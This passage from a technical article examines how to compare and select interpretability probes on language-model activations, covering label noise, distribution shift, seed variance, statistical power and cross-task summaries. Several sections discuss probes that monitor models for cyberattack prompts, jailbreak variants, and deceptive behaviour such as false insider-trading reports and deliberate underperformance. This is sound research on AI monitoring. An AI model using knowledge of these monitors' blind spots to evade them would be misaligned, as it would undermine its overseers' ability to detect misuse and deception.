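The tasks and the SAE probes had also changed, so we can't tell what caused the reversal. The summary metric changed too, from a win rate to an average, and noisier results can raise a win rate without any real improvement. With 50% of the labels flipped, for example, two equally useless probes would each win about half the time.

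Real labelling errors are often not random, so they can bias the choice of probe as well as make it noisier. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and used the majority vote as a new label, which disagreed with the original 25% of the time. Measured against the new labels, logistic regression, an SAE probe and a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences where the old and new labels disagreed, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst. A validation set with the old labels would count the latent's correct answers on those sentences as mistakes.

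Some of the new labels may be wrong. Earlier work had five linguistics PhD students judge the sentences and found 13% disagreement. Subhash and Josh's prompt to the language models also required correct punctuation.

### Prompts of a different kind

In the second condition, covariate shift, the question stays the same but the prompts change. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, with 300 shifted test examples for each:

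- For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the names or used cartoon characters.
- For three tasks about whether a text contains a phrase, they translated the text.
- For grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing datasets of unusually difficult examples.

The training and validation data did not change, so the team again compared logistic regression with one SAE probe. The probe used latents from an SAE with published descriptions so that the team could investigate failures. Logistic regression generalised better. In the earlier study, most of the differences were within the margin of error, but baselines did much better on translated text.

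One of the translated tasks is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent has a validation AUC of 1.0 on this task, but its AUC is 0.64 when the text is in French. The team had the phrase translated into 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Subhash and Josh attribute such failures to the SAEs' training data, which was mostly English. The validation texts were also all in English, so adding more of them could not have exposed the problem.

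These are the eight latents that differed most between the classes in training:

| What the latent responds to | Validation AUC, English | Test AUC, French |
|---|---|---|
| living rooms or parlours | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| computing and engineering terms | 0.922 | 0.451 |
| indoor settings and times of day | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| places within a house | 0.752 | 0.621 |
| numbers and dates | 0.747 | 0.540 |
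| laboratory equipment | 0.732 | 0.648 |
| rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| travel and tourism | 0.670 | 0.453 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.31, though eight latents are far too few to measure it precisely. Choosing the latent with the highest validation AUC still works quite well here, since that latent ranks second in French, 0.008 behind the best. The latent with the second-highest validation AUC does worse than chance in French.

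The team also asked a language model to rank the eight latents by relevance, using their descriptions, and to mark down any that seemed unlikely to generalize to the shifted data. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the shifted test set by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a second task, but didn't help on a third. These gains were small compared with the loss from the shift.

### Ways to choose under shift

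The problem is an old one in domain generalisation, the study of classifiers that must work on sources of data, or domains, that were absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for this problem is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because any such rule relies on an assumption about how the new data will differ. The main options are:

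| How to choose | When it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one method in advance | it has done well on similar problems | no gain from choosing per task |
| Validate on data like the training data | the shift roughly preserves the order of the candidates | an ordinary split |
| Validate on another source, unlike the training and test data | its shift resembles the one to come | one source fewer for training |
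| Leave out each training source in turn | the new source is like one more draw from the same population | many more training runs, each with less data |
| Validate on labelled target data | such labels exist | labels that could have been used for training or testing |

*OoD-Bench* (2021) uses the third option for its image benchmarks. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also tests it, and some of its experiments add a misleading correlation to the validation source that is between the training and test correlations in strength. Kramár and colleagues also make the validation and test data differ on purpose, using harmless prompts unrelated to coding for validation and harmless coding prompts for testing.

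Leaving out whole datasets works like ordinary cross-validation, except that each fold is a dataset. With five datasets and ten candidate recipes, it takes 51 training runs, including the final refit, compared with 11 for a single validation split.

The winning recipe's average is biased upward, as before, so an unbiased estimate requires a sixth dataset or an outer loop that holds out a dataset before selection starts. The average can also be very noisy, even when the datasets are large. If the gap between two recipes has a standard deviation of 0.05 across datasets, the average gap over five datasets has a standard error of 0.022.

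### How the rule changes the ranking

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training algorithms on seven collections of images, each with several domains. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and tried 20 random settings for each algorithm. They then chose among the 20 settings in three ways and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an algorithm that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Its rank depended heavily on the selection rule:

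| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM's rank of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 8th |
| validation data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 2nd |

IRM's rise comes from a single collection, Colored MNIST, where the relationship between a handwritten digit's colour and its label differs in each domain. On this collection, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0% when the settings were chosen on the training domains. With validation data from the test domain, they scored 70.2% and 58.5%. On the other six collections, IRM remained 1.8 points behind ordinary training on average, even with validation data from the test domain. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and its baseline on the training domains would have exaggerated IRM's advantage.

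Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call model selection on the test domain an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. They point out that someone with unlimited access to labelled target data could train on it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

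Leaving out each training domain in turn for validation did worse than validating on the training domains, although it seems better suited to the problem. The average accuracy of ordinary training fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. Most of this loss also came from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. With one set aside for testing and another for validation, each run could train on just one. On the other six collections, the loss was 0.8 points. The method therefore seems to need a reasonable number of training domains.

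### Recent evidence from probes

There are enough public datasets of malicious prompts to test probes on whole datasets left out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, and merged two of the datasets for testing. A logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets.

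Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can often get the label right by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. This can't be the whole explanation, since Fomin also found a large gap in accuracy on datasets with both kinds of prompt. The AUC of 0.912 also pools scores from 17 probes. If one probe gives high scores to everything in its left-out dataset, the pooled AUC falls even if that probe ranks its prompts correctly.

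The same pattern appeared with three other language models:

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Someone choosing between these models by cross-validation would prefer either Qwen model to Llama, even though probes on Llama do much better on unfamiliar datasets. The left-out scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin used left-out accuracy to choose the layer and token position for these models.

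Even holding out whole datasets for validation may not identify a choice that works well on a new dataset. On Llama, reading the last token before the model's reply instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on one attack dataset from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on another from 71% to 29%. Ordinary probes were more accurate than SAE probes on Llama (81.8% against 74.5%) but less accurate on Gemma (68.3% against 76.2%). These accuracies use a fixed threshold of 0.5, which may explain some of the ordinary probe's low accuracy on Gemma, since its AUC there was high.

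Validation data can also consistently favour the wrong method. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes for distinguishing true from false statements, made with eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. Linear discriminant analysis did better than simpler probes on the kind of data it was trained on, but worse on other datasets. It would therefore be a mistake to choose it for its in-distribution score if the probe needs to generalise.

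The study chose the probe that generalised best by comparing every pair of probes on the datasets that neither was trained on and keeping the one with the most wins. On average, this probe reached 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probes trained directly on each dataset. The study chose the probe using validation examples and measured its accuracy on separate test examples, but both came from the same 18 datasets. The 92.8% figure could therefore be too high for a new dataset.

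For deception, Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how much a better choice could gain. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then reduced the activations to the top 100 principal components of the training data and looked for a subset that would transfer better:

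| How they chose the components | False reports about insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| none: all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| a language model's ratings of descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

All these probes learned their weights from the role-play data, so the large gains in the last row come only from choosing better components. Yoo and Skapars treat that row as an upper bound, because it requires target labels that a practitioner may not have. Ranking the components by how heavily the original probe relied on them gave no improvement over using all the activations. The language model instead rated how likely each component was to generalise, based on descriptions of the training examples at the component's two extremes. Its ratings recovered 78% of the possible gain on one dataset and 25% on the other, without using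 any target data.

Selection sometimes offers little benefit. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each user's message and trained probes on the resulting activations, holding out whole datasets. For probes that combine many tokens, adding an instruction improved performance in 110 of 120 combinations of probe, model, layer and instruction. The best instruction varied, but the effective ones usually differed by no more than about one AUC point. This makes s_T small in the formula above, so fixing any one of them in advance sacrifices little performance.

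For probes that read a single token, the choice mattered more. Asking Llama to read the message carefully lowered the average AUC by only 0.4 points, but on one dataset the AUC fell from 83 to 63. A developer who expects similar traffic would need to check that dataset's score separately.

Leaving out datasets is also a weak test if they all have the same format. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe trained on statements about geography had an AUC of at least 0.965 on statements about science at every layer of a small language model. But all the statements followed the same template, so the paper cautions that the probe may have learned the template's structure instead of anything specific to deception.

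## How much do probe results vary between seeds, samples and datasets?

Repeating a probe comparison will give a different result, and the size of the difference depends on what changes between runs. A new seed may make little difference, new training and test examples usually make more, and a different task can reverse the result. An error bar often covers only one of these sources of variation, so readers need to know which one to tell what the result supports.

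### Variation on a single task

Suppose a researcher compares two probes on one task. The difference in test AUC could have come out differently with other test examples, other training examples, or another seed for the probes' starting weights. The standard deviations in this table are invented:

| Source of variation | One seed | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| test examples | 0.015 | 0.015 |
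| training examples | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| starting weights | 0.006 | 0.0019 |
| all three together | 0.020 | 0.019 |

If the sources are independent, their variances add, so the largest one accounts for most of the total. Averaging over ten seeds hardly reduces that total. The standard error computed from the spread of the ten seeds is 0.0019, which is ten times too small for a claim about new data.

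In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) train probes to tell which demographic group a text mentions. For each setting, they split one dataset into cross-validation folds in five different ways. They point out that some of their error bars show how much the AUC changes between these splits, but not how much it would change with a new dataset.

### From one task to many

Let D_t be the measured difference between two methods on task t. We can write it as

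D_t = μ + b_t + e_t

Here μ is the average difference over all tasks of the kind we care about. The task effect b_t is the amount by which the true difference on task t departs from that average, and it has standard deviation τ. The measurement noise e_t combines the three sources in the table and has standard deviation s. With T independent tasks, the mean of the measured differences has standard error

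√((τ² + s²) / T)

If the claim concerns only the tasks tested, the task effects are part of what we want to measure, so they no longer count as error. The standard error is then s/√T. With τ = 0.03 and s = 0.02, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Standard error, claim about new tasks | Standard error, claim about these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.0071 |
| 113 | 0.0034 | 0.0019 |

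More test examples reduce only s. With eight tasks and unlimited data for each, the standard error for new tasks would still be 0.011. Sixteen tasks with the original amount of data would reduce it to 0.009.

In practice, s differs between tasks, so the formula uses the average of s² over the tasks. If the classes are balanced, two probes have AUCs near 0.85, and the correlation is 0.8 as assumed earlier, the difference in AUC varies from test sampling alone. Its standard deviation is about 0.025 on the smallest test sets that Kantamneni and colleagues use, and about 0.006 on one of average size.

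To support a claim about new tasks, researchers can calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the measured differences across tasks by √T. That standard deviation already includes both τ and s, so they don't need to know the two separately. They need a separate estimate of s only if they want to restrict the claim to the tasks tested, or to work out how much the true difference varies between tasks.

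Variation between tasks matters to someone with a single new task. Suppose we know that the mean difference between two methods is exactly 0.005. If the true differences on individual tasks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the method with the higher average is better on only 57% of tasks. The average may therefore be a poor guide to the next task even when its standard error is small.

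### Related tasks count for less

The formula assumes that the task effects are independent. However, 21 of the 113 tasks involve detecting whether a text contains a given phrase, such as "high school", "blood pressure" or "credit card", and a method that detects one phrase well probably detects the others well too.

If m tasks have task effects with correlation ρ, the variance of their average effect is

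τ² × (1 + (m−1)ρ) / m

If the m tasks were independent, the variance of the estimate of μ would be τ²/m. With a correlation of ρ between tasks, they carry as much information about μ as m / (1 + (m−1)ρ) independent tasks. For 21 tasks and ρ = 0.5, this is 21/11, or about 1.9. Adding more tasks would hardly help, since this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

These phrase tasks can also distort the average over the whole collection. If the other 92 tasks are independent and every task gets equal weight, the task effects average out only as well as they would over 40 independent tasks, and the standard error rises from 0.0034 to 0.0051. Most of this loss of precision occurs because one shared effect determines 21/113 of the mean. Giving the phrase tasks less weight would raise the equivalent number of independent tasks back to about 94.

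The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and other tasks besides the phrase tasks are related. Three are about athletes' sports, three about boroughs of New York and three about categories of news story from one collection. Tasks with the same source may also share prompts, which would make their measurement noise correlated too. A researcher can allow for both kinds of correlation by resampling whole families of tasks, rather than individual tasks, when computing a standard error.

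### One hundred seeds for each design

To measure the effect of choosing among their 100 seeds, Kramár and colleagues ranked the seeds by validation loss and compared the test loss (their weighted error rate) of the best seed with that of the middle one, which they call the median seed.

Their designs differ mainly in pooling. Besides linear and attention probes, they include MultiMax, which has several learned scoring directions and adds up the highest token score in each. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. These are the test losses for five of the ten designs:

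| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest ten-token window (selected design) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| attention over the whole prompt | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| linear, mean over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across all ten designs, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Most of the average came from two designs, MultiMax (a reduction of 0.023) and a version of the window design that also takes the highest token score (0.031). Without these two, the average reduction would be about 0.003. For one linear probe, choosing the seed slightly increased the test loss.

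The designs that take a maximum over single tokens tend to vary most. This is probably because one high-scoring token can raise an alarm, and some test prompts have about a million tokens, so a small change in the probe's weights could affect many decisions. The linear probe that averages over tokens hardly varies, as we would expect because its training problem is convex.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that the choice of design matters much more than the choice of seed. At median seeds, they report a test loss of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for a linear probe, a gap more than 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. However, the lowest median in their detailed results is 0.027, and 0.025 appears there only for seeds chosen on validation data, so the gap at median seeds is probably 0.037.

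With this correction, the gap between the best design and a weak one is about five times the average gain from choosing a seed, rather than 13 times. That barely affects the conclusion, but the choice of which designs to compare does. The four best designs have median-seed losses between 0.027 and 0.031, so for someone choosing among those, the seed matters about as much as the design.

Kramár and colleagues also tested seeds on 12 of the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, using Gemma-2-9B. On average, the best of 100 seeds had a test AUC 0.011 higher than the median seed, while the best design beat the linear probe by 0.109. But the linear probe was poorly trained. Its median AUC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression from the earlier study, and Kramár and colleagues blame training settings meant for much larger probes. They also tested probes designed by AlphaEvolve,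 a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. These probes beat the logistic regression by only 0.031, which is about three times the gain from choosing the best seed, whereas the best design's lead over the linear probe was about ten times that gain.

The linear probe also gained the most from using the best seed on these tasks (0.014), which may be another sign that its training stopped too early.

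### The best possible seed

On the cyberattack data, the seed with the lowest test loss beat the median seed by 0.021 on average, while the seed chosen on validation data beat it by 0.008. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might close some of this gap. Choosing on validation data achieved about a third of the possible gain, which is what we would expect from the previous section's formula for the winner's advantage if validation and test losses had a correlation of about 0.36 across seeds.

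However, finding the best possible seed requires looking at the test data. Its test loss is the lowest of 100 noisy scores, so it is too low for the same reason that a winning validation score is too high. Some of the 0.021 is luck on those particular prompts, which no validation set could help obtain. Measuring the rest would require choosing the seed on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other.

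Seed noise can also distort a search over probe designs. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs. The weighted validation error fell sharply early in the search, but they believe much of this drop came from lucky seeds. The designs it found improved less on the test data than they had during the search. They reduced the noise by evaluating each design with several seeds.

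### Repeating the choice of seed

To compare two designs, Kramár and colleagues ask how often one would beat the other if someone repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best seed. Training 100 new probes many times would be expensive, so they use a bootstrap on the probes they already have. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 of design A's seeds at random, with replacement.
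2. Keep the one with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
3. Do the same for design B.
4. Repeat many times and count how often A has the lower test loss.

The selected design beat both linear probes in every comparison, the attention probe in more than 99.6% and MultiMax in more than 99.9%. It was almost level with the other two leading designs, beating AlphaEvolve's final design in 51% of comparisons and the version of itself that takes the highest token score in 48%. Kramár and colleagues describe all three as significantly better than every baseline, but they report only that the highest-token-score version beat the attention probe in more than 91% of comparisons.

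A frequency near 0.5 means that a repetition could easily reverse the order, but it doesn't show that the two designs are equally good. Two designs could have a frequency of 0.51 because both always score about 0.026, or because their scores vary widely and overlap.

These frequencies also depend mostly on the test losses of three seeds per design, rather than on all 100 probes. The seed with the lowest validation loss appears at least once in 63% of the resamples, and is selected whenever it appears. The second-best seed is selected in another 23% and the third-best in 9%, so these three account for about 95% of the selections.

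Kramár and colleagues accounted for this problem in their error bars. They fitted a smooth distribution to each design's pairs of validation and test losses, generated 20,000 sets of artificial seeds from it, and picked the seed with the lowest validation loss from each set. The error bar is the range that contains the middle 95% of the picked seeds' test losses. For some designs it lies almost entirely below the reported loss, because the real seed they chose did worse on the test data than a typical artificial pick.

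### Seed intervals and test-sampling intervals

Every step of this bootstrap uses the same test prompts, so a frequency of 1 means only that the same design would nearly always win on those prompts. It might not win on new ones.

Kramár and colleagues calculate a different kind of interval for the language models they compare with their probes. They run each model once, with no random sampling, so there are no seeds to vary. The interval covers the error from testing on a limited number of prompts. An error rate p on n prompts has variance p(1−p)/n, and they combine these variances across the test datasets using the squares of the weights in the loss.

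The probes' intervals are typically wider, but it would be a mistake to compare the two directly, since they leave out different things:

| What someone wants to know | What they have to vary |
|---|---|
| how often this trained probe will be wrong on similar prompts | test examples |
| how well the design would do if another team trained it on the same data and kept the best of 100 seeds | seeds |
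| how well it would do if that team also collected its own data | seeds, training data and validation data |
| how well it would do on another kind of misuse | tasks |

In each of the last three cases, the researcher also has to allow for the limited number of test examples. Someone about to deploy one particular probe can ignore variation between seeds, because the probe's weights are already fixed. They need the test-sampling interval, which Kramár and colleagues don't give for their probes.

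Probe results can vary substantially. The selected probe raised a false alarm on ten of the 812 very long harmless prompts in the test set, a rate of 1.23% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Training the probe with more seeds doesn't make this estimate more precise.

The variance formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. The researchers made one test dataset by applying known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) to their short attack prompts, and another by having Gemini rewrite attacks as stories. If a probe misses one version of an attack, it may well miss other versions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

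### How much data it takes to separate two probes

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which for a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With τ = 0.03 and s = 0.02 as before, eight tasks are enough to detect a mean difference of 0.036, and 113 independent tasks are enough for 0.0095. Finding no significant difference on eight tasks is therefore only weak evidence against a gain of 0.01, which would take about 100 tasks to detect.

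Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, studied power on a single task. They used McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If the probes disagree in this way on a share q of the examples and their accuracies differ by d, the number of test examples needed for 80% power is roughly

n = 7.85 × q / d²

For q = 0.15 and d = 0.03, this is about 1,300. Halving the difference to 0.015 raises it to 5,200.

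Zhu and colleagues estimated power by simulation, repeatedly sampling from the test data and counting how often the test was significant. They compared set-ups built on BERT and on GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, like fastText. They tried test sets of 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 examples, with four times as many for training:

| Set-ups compared | Task | Average gap in accuracy, by dataset size | Smallest test set with enough power |
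|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a deliberately damaged BERT | detect swapped words | 0.09 to 0.15 | 256 |
| BERT and GloVe | verb tense | 0.01 to 0.05 | 4,096 |
| logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | detect swapped words | 0.01 to 0.02 | none of those tried |

They damaged BERT by training it further on sentences with scrambled words. They interpret the last row as a comparison where no real difference exists. That may be right, but low power can't establish it. The result also holds only for that task, since the same two classifiers did differ when predicting sentence length.

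Zhu and colleagues also propose choosing the size of a dataset from a small pilot study. They take half the gap found in the pilot and calculate how many training examples would guarantee that a probe's accuracy is within that distance of the best it could reach. The calculation uses a bound from learning theory that depends on the number of possible probes.

These recommendations are best treated as a rough heuristic. The required size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so noise in the pilot strongly affects the result. For BERT and GloVe, the recommendation ranged from about 158,000 training examples to 4.6 million, although 16,384 had been enough in the simulations.

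Zhu and colleagues also miscount the possible probes. A linear probe on BERT has 769 weights, including the constant, and each is a 32-bit number that can take 2³² values. There are therefore (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but the paper's calculation uses 769 × 2³². With the correct count, the recommended sizes would be about 350 times larger, far more than anyone needs in practice. The simulated power doesn't depend on the bound, so this mistake doesn't affect the table.

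### When is an AUC better than chance?

A probe that has learned nothing will still rarely score exactly 0.5. For a fixed probe and a separate test set, the chance AUC has a known standard deviation:

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

With 150 positive and 150 negative examples, the standard error of the AUC for a probe that performs at chance is 0.033. An AUC above 0.555 would then be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

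Cross-validation complicates this, because every example helps train the probes that score the other folds. Hai and Li measured the effect by running their whole procedure on noise features, usually 1,000 times for each combination of settings. The AUC averaged about 0.5, as expected, but its standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀.

They had also been averaging over five ways of splitting the data into folds. An earlier version of their analysis had treated the five AUCs as independent and divided σ₀ by √5. But the five splits use the same examples, so their AUCs are nearly the same and averaging them removes little noise. The false positive rates on pure noise were:

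| Standard deviation used in the test | AUC needed for significance, 300 examples | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| σ₀/√5 | 0.525 | 22% to 32% |
| σ₀ | 0.555 | 7% to 11% |
| 1.4 × σ₀ | 0.577 | 2% to 4% |

Hai and Li adopted the last of these tests. They chose the factor of 1.4 to cover the largest inflation they had measured, with some margin, so it is slightly too strict for their own data and may not suit a different procedure. Other researchers can find their own factor by running their full procedure, including any choice of layer or settings, on noise. The noise must have the same structure as the real data. When Hai and Li drew more examples than their pool contained, so that some appeared twice, even the stricter test gave 12% false positives.

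Testing many probes also makes false positives more likely. Sets of 24 uncorrected tests on pure noise produced at least one false positive 83% to 95% of the time. The stricter test, combined with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, reduced this to 3% or less in the settings with 1,000 repetitions.

An AUC that is not significantly above 0.5 may simply mean that there was too little data. In Hai and Li's experiments, only a share α of the texts mentions a demographic group. The other texts are neutral and have random labels. Even if a probe recognises every mention, it can only guess when both texts in a positive-negative pair are neutral, so the highest AUC it can expect is about

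1 − (1−α)² / 2

An ideal probe's expected AUC is 0.755 when 30% of the texts mention a group, but 0.549 when 5% do. With 300 texts, an AUC of 0.549 is below even the uncorrected significance threshold of 0.555, although the model may represent the groups clearly. Reaching 80% power would take about 870 texts with an ideal probe and a separate test set. Trained probes need more, because they also have to learn the right direction from data in which most labels are random.

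## Which summary across tasks gives the soundest comparison?

Researchers who test two methods on many tasks have to combine the differences in AUC from each task. Their choice of summary can determine which method appears better.

Suppose the true difference between methods A and B is 0.005 in A's favor on eight tasks and 0.08 in B's favor on two. Each difference measured on validation data also includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

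| Summary | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | How much would the average AUC change if A replaced B everywhere? | −0.012 |
| Win rate | On what share of tasks is A better? | 80% |
| Mean rank | What place does A usually take among the methods compared? | 1.2, against 1.8 for B |
| Selection count | How often would validation data pick A? | about 4.8 tasks in 10 |
| Mean marginal gain | How much would the average AUC change if A joined B in the candidate set? | about +0.0024 |

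The last two rows depend on the validation noise. On each of the eight tasks that A wins, its lead is a quarter of a standard deviation, so A is selected with probability 0.60. On the other two, A is four standard deviations behind and is almost never selected. A therefore adds 0.005 on an average of 4.8 of the ten tasks, which is a gain of 0.0024 per task. Without validation noise, the gain would be 0.004.

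So replacing B with A would be a mistake, but adding A to the candidates helps slightly. The mean difference is the right summary for deciding whether to replace B, and the mean marginal gain is the right one for deciding whether to add A. The win rate and the mean rank are a poor basis for either decision because they don't measure the size of each win or loss. They are mainly useful when scores on different tasks have no common scale.

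### Can AUCs from different tasks be averaged?

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) argues against averaging scores across data sets in most cases, because scores from unrelated problems may not be comparable and because averages are sensitive to outliers. One total failure can outweigh fair results everywhere else. He makes an exception for sets of related problems, such as text-mining problems with similar properties.

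Probing tasks partly fit this exception. The AUC has the same meaning on every yes/no task, but equal differences in AUC may not be equally important. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the share of pairs that the probe ranks wrongly, while going from 0.70 to 0.71 reduces it by only a thirtieth. A researcher could average relative reductions in error instead, but these become unstable when the AUC is near 1, as it is on many easy probing tasks.

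Sensitivity to outliers is sometimes desirable. Someone who needs detectors for all ten tasks will be affected by A's two large losses, and the mean counts them in full. Demšar, by contrast, prefers classifiers that behave well on as many problems as possible, and A looks good by that standard. Reporting the median (+0.005 here) alongside the mean and naming the tasks with the largest differences would show readers how much a few tasks affect the average.

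### A win rate that rose and fell with the baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues examined why an earlier study by Anthropic researchers (Bricken and others, 2024) had found SAE probes slightly ahead of baselines. One difference was that the Anthropic probes used every token of the prompt, taking the highest value that each latent reached on any token. The baseline did the same with each number in the activation vector, but a single number rarely has a meaning of its own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of baseline works poorly.

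They pooled their own SAE probes over tokens in the same way and compared them with logistic regression on the last token. The SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a way to use all the tokens too, by training a probe with two learned directions, q and v:

score = Σ_t a_t × (x_t · v), where the weights a_t are the softmax of x_t · q over all tokens

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t. The direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe detects at that token. When validation data was used to choose between the last-token and pooled versions for each side of the comparison, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

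| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate | Wins out of 46 (inferred) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% | 1 | 0.4% to 11% |
| highest value over tokens | last token | 19.6% | 9 | 11% to 33% |
| chosen from the two above | last token or attention, chosen on validation data | 8.7% | 4 | 3% to 20% |

The counts of wins are an inference. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets but lists AUCs for only 46, and no whole number of wins out of 60 gives any of the three percentages. All three fit 46. Counting wins directly from the listed AUCs also gives 1, 9 and 4, provided that a win requires a lead of more than 0.005. The paper mentions no such margin. If every lead counts, the numbers are 1, 11 and 7, and the last win rate would be 15% instead of 8.7%. (This check has to use the better test AUC on each side for the last comparison, because the list contains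 no validation scores.)

The last two win rates come from the same tasks, so comparing them task by task is better than relying on their intervals, which overlap a good deal. By the same count, six of the nine wins disappeared with the stronger baseline and one new win appeared. If losing and gaining a win were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen 12.5% of the time, so the fall in the win rate is weak evidence by itself.

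The average AUCs give a clearer picture. These also come from the listed figures, so they are approximate:

| Comparison | Mean difference in AUC |
|---|---|
| last-token SAE probe minus last-token baseline | −0.015 |
| pooled SAE probe minus last-token baseline | −0.010 |
| pooled SAE probe minus attention baseline | −0.016 |

Pooling raised the SAE probes' average by about 0.005 and the baselines' by about 0.006, so the gap hardly changed once both used all the tokens. The win rate rose ninefold, but the average improved only slightly. Pooling helped a great deal on a few tasks, such as detecting happiness in tweets, where the relevant words can be anywhere in the text. It also lowered the SAE probe's AUC on some tasks about the relation between two sentences, but this didn't affect the win rate because the SAE probe had already been losing on those tasks.

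### Counting how often validation data pick a method

A selection count gives each selection the same weight, whether the chosen probe leads by 0.001 or by 0.1. It also depends on how many variants each side includes, so it can be misleading even though it seems to show which method a practitioner would use.

If A in the ten-task example came in five variants with independent validation errors and the same true AUC as the original, while B still had one version, some version of A would be selected on about 7.2 tasks instead of 4.8. Adding variants would therefore raise A's selection count by 50% without improving the method.

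The comparison on 113 tasks had six SAE probes and five baseline methods. If all eleven were equally good and their errors independent, SAE probes would win about 62 tasks (6/11, or 55%). They won 14 (12%). Counting every setting separately gives the same expected share, since there were 60 SAE candidates and 50 baseline candidates.

The 55% benchmark is probably too high because the six SAE probes are similar. All are logistic regressions, and they form three pairs, each using latents from the same SAE. If, in the extreme case, all six had identical errors and the baselines' errors were independent, the SAE probes would count as one candidate among six. The expected count would then be about 19 tasks, with a standard deviation of 4 if the tasks were independent, so a count of 14 would be unremarkable. The selection count therefore doesn't establish that SAE probes were worse. The direct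 comparison of test AUCs is much stronger evidence.

The tie-breaking rule that favoured SAE probes also raised their counts when there were few training examples. Anyone who reports a selection count should therefore give the number of ties and the number of candidates on each side.

### Significance tests over tasks

Three common tests assess whether the results on a set of tasks could be due to chance. All three use one observation per task, so the sample size is the number of tasks rather than the number of prompts.

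The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. With fewer than about 30 tasks, it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and Demšar points out that small samples are also too small to check this. The sign test uses only the number of wins and losses. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which he recommends for comparing two classifiers, comes somewhere between them:

1. Rank the tasks by the absolute size of the difference, giving tied tasks their average rank.
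2. Add up the ranks of the tasks that the first method won, and separately those of the tasks that the second method won.
3. Take the smaller sum, T, and compare it with the values expected if each difference were equally likely to have either sign.

For more than about 25 tasks, T is close to normal, and for N tasks

z = (T − N(N+1)/4) / √(N(N+1)(2N+1)/24)

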